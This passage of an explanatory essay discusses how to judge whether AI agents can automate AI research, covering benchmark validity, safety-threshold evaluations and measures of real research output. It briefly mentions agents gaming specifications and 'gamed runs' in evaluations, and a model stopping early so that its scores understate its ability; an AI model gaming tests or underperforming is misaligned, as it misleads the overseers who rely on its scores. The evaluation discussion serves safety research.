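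In both studies, mid-2026 agents were much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones were worth running. Both studies are small and the models have since changed, so the results are better evidence of where agents failed than of how often.

### The case for an objective endpoint

One argument for benchmarks is that expert opinion is a poor standard too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets accepted.

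A measured result is harder to dispute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of training steps that a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of error. Rules set what the agents could change. A method counted as a record only if its average result met the target by a statistically significant margin, so one lucky seed was not enough. The agents found better ways to update the model's weights and to change the learning rate over time. Kirgis and colleagues list the project among those reporting that agents beat a human baseline.

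Other teams also build some of the checks needed to support a claim about a method into the search. In each round of an experiment by A-EVO Lab, eight identical agents start from the same training code. Seven try different changes, and the eighth runs the unchanged baseline so the team can measure the noise.

Agents have already done useful safety research. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports on an August 2026 study in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce specific kinds of bad behaviour. The agents improved the target model's results on all ten benchmarks without making it worse overall, and their best method beat those proposed by experienced human researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, versus $150 for the researchers. According to the study, such methods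 help only as far as the benchmarks reflect the real goal, and people still have to build and maintain those benchmarks.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* points out that the most direct test, asking an agent to train a next-generation model, would be far too expensive, so it has agents speed up the training of a small image classifier instead. This task is well defined, and people have worked on it enough to set a serious standard, though some easy gains remain.

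This reply is strong, because a method that reaches a fixed target in fewer steps has done so whatever a reviewer thinks of it, and much of AI progress may consist of gains like this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. If it depends mostly on improving such measures, agents could speed it up considerably without writing a paper that an expert would accept.

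Someone still has to choose the target. The endpoint in a speed contest works because people had already decided that the error level, data and model size were worth studying. A good result is strong evidence that a method works in that setting, but researchers still need the further tests from the car example to claim that it works more widely or that the idea is new.

Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. Kirgis and colleagues switched to Opus 4.8 after an older OpenAI model failed to use their scaffold effectively, and their pilot runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers. They also cite a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Without those prompts, its score would have partly reflected its early stopping. Evaluators who claim that a model cannot do something should state which scaffolds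 and budgets they tried, as they should when comparing agents.

### From task scores to research ability

A capability claim depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability the claim is about. MLE-bench measures performance on Kaggle competitions, but the ability of interest is usually machine-learning engineering or research. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the competitions leave out part of that work, because the organisers have already chosen the problem, the data and the metric.

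MLE-bench never requires an agent to choose a dataset, and the results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. Both of their expert reviewers criticised the agents' choice of data, which consisted largely of hand-picked or artificial examples. An agent that repeatedly makes this mistake could still do well on MLE-bench.

The skills that MLE-bench tests are probably necessary for automated research but not sufficient. If so, a model that fails almost every task despite a good scaffold and a generous budget is unlikely to automate research on its own. Success is less informative, because the model may still lack other skills that research requires. Low scores on MLE-bench were therefore reassuring in 2024, but the best unflagged agents now win medals on about 60% of its tasks, so the benchmark can no longer offer that reassurance.

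Under their safety frameworks, developers use capability claims to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the company's Preparedness Framework to three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It treats all three as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places them below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

The main danger in using a score to support a research finding is accepting a gain that is not real, whereas the main danger in using one to judge whether a model falls below a safety threshold is missing an ability the model has. A safety evaluation should therefore look at a model's best attempts as well as its average, try several scaffolds and long time limits, and examine gamed runs by hand instead of just counting them as failures. An average over single attempts in one scaffold is weak evidence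 that a model falls below a threshold.

Evidence from real use may also support a different conclusion from test results. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised Sol's help in post-training a smaller model, which it said had saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card does not mention this. One such episode does not necessarily put a model above the threshold, since the company chose which success to publicise, but a benchmark cannot supply this kind of evidence.

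### Linking scores to real research output

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat evaluations as early indicators of whether agents could automate AI research. They give two reasons why benchmark results may not reflect what happens inside companies. Current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and rarely test how well agents generate research ideas or choose which to pursue. It is also unclear how much a higher-scoring agent would raise productivity when it has to fit into a real team's work.

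They therefore propose tracking several other measures alongside evaluations, including these:

| Measure | What it could add to a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of human and AI work | how agents and people perform under the same conditions |
| How researchers spend their time | whether their work is moving from running experiments to checking them |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | how often errors in AI-produced work got past people |
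| Researcher numbers, use of computing power, and capital's share of spending | whether companies are replacing labour with computing |

Each of these measures is ambiguous on its own. For example, a company may spend more on computing because it is training larger models, and researchers may check less because the work has improved or because they are in a hurry. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the measures together so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses. They also suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors.

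OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

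Success rates on tasks that researchers delegate to agents are closer to research output than a Kaggle medal is, but they have a selection problem that a fixed benchmark avoids. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in its agents' success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned to give agents only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. A company could correct for this by having agents attempt a random sample of all research tasks, including those people would normally keep for themselves.

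Completing tasks is also different from directing research. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating results. Agent use had grown across the phases since January, but agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

An outside test in November suggests a similar gap between scores and the quality of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. The index could still be useful, because a model with a higher score could do better work than one with a lower score, even if neither is good enough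 to replace an employee.

To establish that a benchmark predicts research ability, evaluators would need to compare scores with research performance across many models. They could fix the scaffold and budget, record each model's benchmark score, and then have each model attempt research tasks that real teams need done. The teams would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the benchmark also predicted the outcomes for models released later, its scores would be some evidence of research ability. If it ranked models correctly on routine engineering but not on choosing experiments, it would support only the engineering part of the capability claim.

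The most direct evidence would be agents' contributions to finished research. Infobae reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea, and agents had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

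These accounts come from the company's own staff, who may misremember who thought of what. A log kept during the work would be more reliable if it recorded who proposed each change, which tests the change passed, and whether it ended up in the released model. Researchers could then check whether the agents that score highest on benchmarks are also the ones whose proposals are included in the released model.
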